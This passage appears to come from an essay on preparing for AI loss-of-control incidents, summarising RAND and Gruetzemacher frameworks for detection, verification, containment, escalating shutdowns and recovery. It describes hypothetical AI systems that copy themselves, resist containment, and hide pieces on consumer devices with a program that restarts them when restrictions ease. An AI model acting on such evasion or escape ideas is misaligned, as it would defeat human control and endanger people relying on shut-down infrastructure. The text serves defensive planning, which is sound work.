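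Responders might contain an AI system that kept copying itself, but only for as long as they kept up the containment measures. They could not keep a hospital network disconnected forever, for example.

Past crises offer some guidance here, though more from medicine than from computing. COVID-19 also spread by itself, and countries recovered from the emergency through vaccines, immunity and changes in behaviour, even though the virus still circulates. That is a useful precedent for living with a lasting harm, but recovery took years and millions of people died. Unlike the virus, an AI system might also try to defeat the response.

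Irreversible harm also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Exchanges could improve the trading pauses that malfunctioned in August 2015 because the market survived the failure. A government might not get a second chance to contain an AI system that had permanently escaped human control. Kapoor and Narayanan's best reply is that smaller incidents would come first. If they are wrong, governments would have no earlier failures to learn from before facing an irreversible one.

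Bengio and colleagues now give resilience its own section in their agenda, alongside assessing risks, building safe systems and controlling them. They explain that growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which supports applying past lessons to the incidents seen so far.

### Plans for loss of control

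Even specialists planning for the worst cases start from ordinary incident response. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) organise the work into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation, steps a computer-security team would recognise. They consider firewalls, malware detection and similar safeguards essential but warn that these may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

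Somani and colleagues' most important finding is that in July 2025 there were no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, or even a shared definition of such an incident. NIST and its partner agencies supplied a definition in October 2026, when they defined a control incident. Somani and colleagues also recommend regular exercises for AI developers and ask governments to consider compulsory reporting, as do people planning for much less dramatic events.

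*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out four steps: detection, verification, response and recovery. Gruetzemacher says these closely match the cycle in NIST's 2012 guide, which NIST has since dropped. The new step is verification, which means confirming that an AI system is out of control before anyone takes drastic action.

He considers only catastrophic cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Responders need a plan for the extremely costly cases. He thinks a response plan is pointless for the impossible ones, and that governments should work beforehand to make control recoverable, for example by making sure that people can physically shut down energy infrastructure in a way that no software can override. This limits what any playbook can do, new or old.

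Among the extremely damaging cases, Gruetzemacher separates accidents from contests with a hostile system. In an accident, many AI systems might react to one another faster than people could follow. He would use automatic circuit breakers, which he compares to trading halts and emergency shutdowns at nuclear power stations, because disconnecting the systems from one another should stop the trouble. He thinks governments and companies could install them now with fairly little political difficulty.

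He proposes a series of increasingly severe measures against a hostile AI system, an idea he takes from nuclear strategy. Officials might first isolate one system, then cut off networks and data centres, and as a last resort shut down power and industry. They would keep each measure in place until they had verified that it was safe to lift, because lifting it too early would return everyone to where they started.

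Gruetzemacher therefore adds a stage between containment and recovery, in which responders remove the threat. To show why this could be difficult, he imagines an AI system that hides pieces of itself on many consumer devices, along with a small program that follows the news and restarts the system when officials begin relaxing their restrictions. Computer-security teams face a similar task, but Binance was able to clean up its systems again after its first attempt failed in June 2026. A government that has already shut down national networks might not be able to order a second shutdown.

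His framework is untested, and he deliberately leaves out how to detect and verify a loss of control. Those steps failed at OpenAI in 2026. The gap is especially serious for his most severe measures, since shutting down power could deprive billions of people of medicine, food and water. He says officials would need extremely high confidence before ordering a shutdown, and concedes they might not be able to get it quickly.

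He also recommends strengthening food supplies, medicine distribution and backup power, because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the country can survive it. Here, preparing for the worst case takes the same work as preparing for an ordinary outage. If the forty hospitals had practised treating patients for a week without their networks, they would be better prepared for a criminal attack, and officials could cut off those networks to stop a runaway AI system with less risk to patients.
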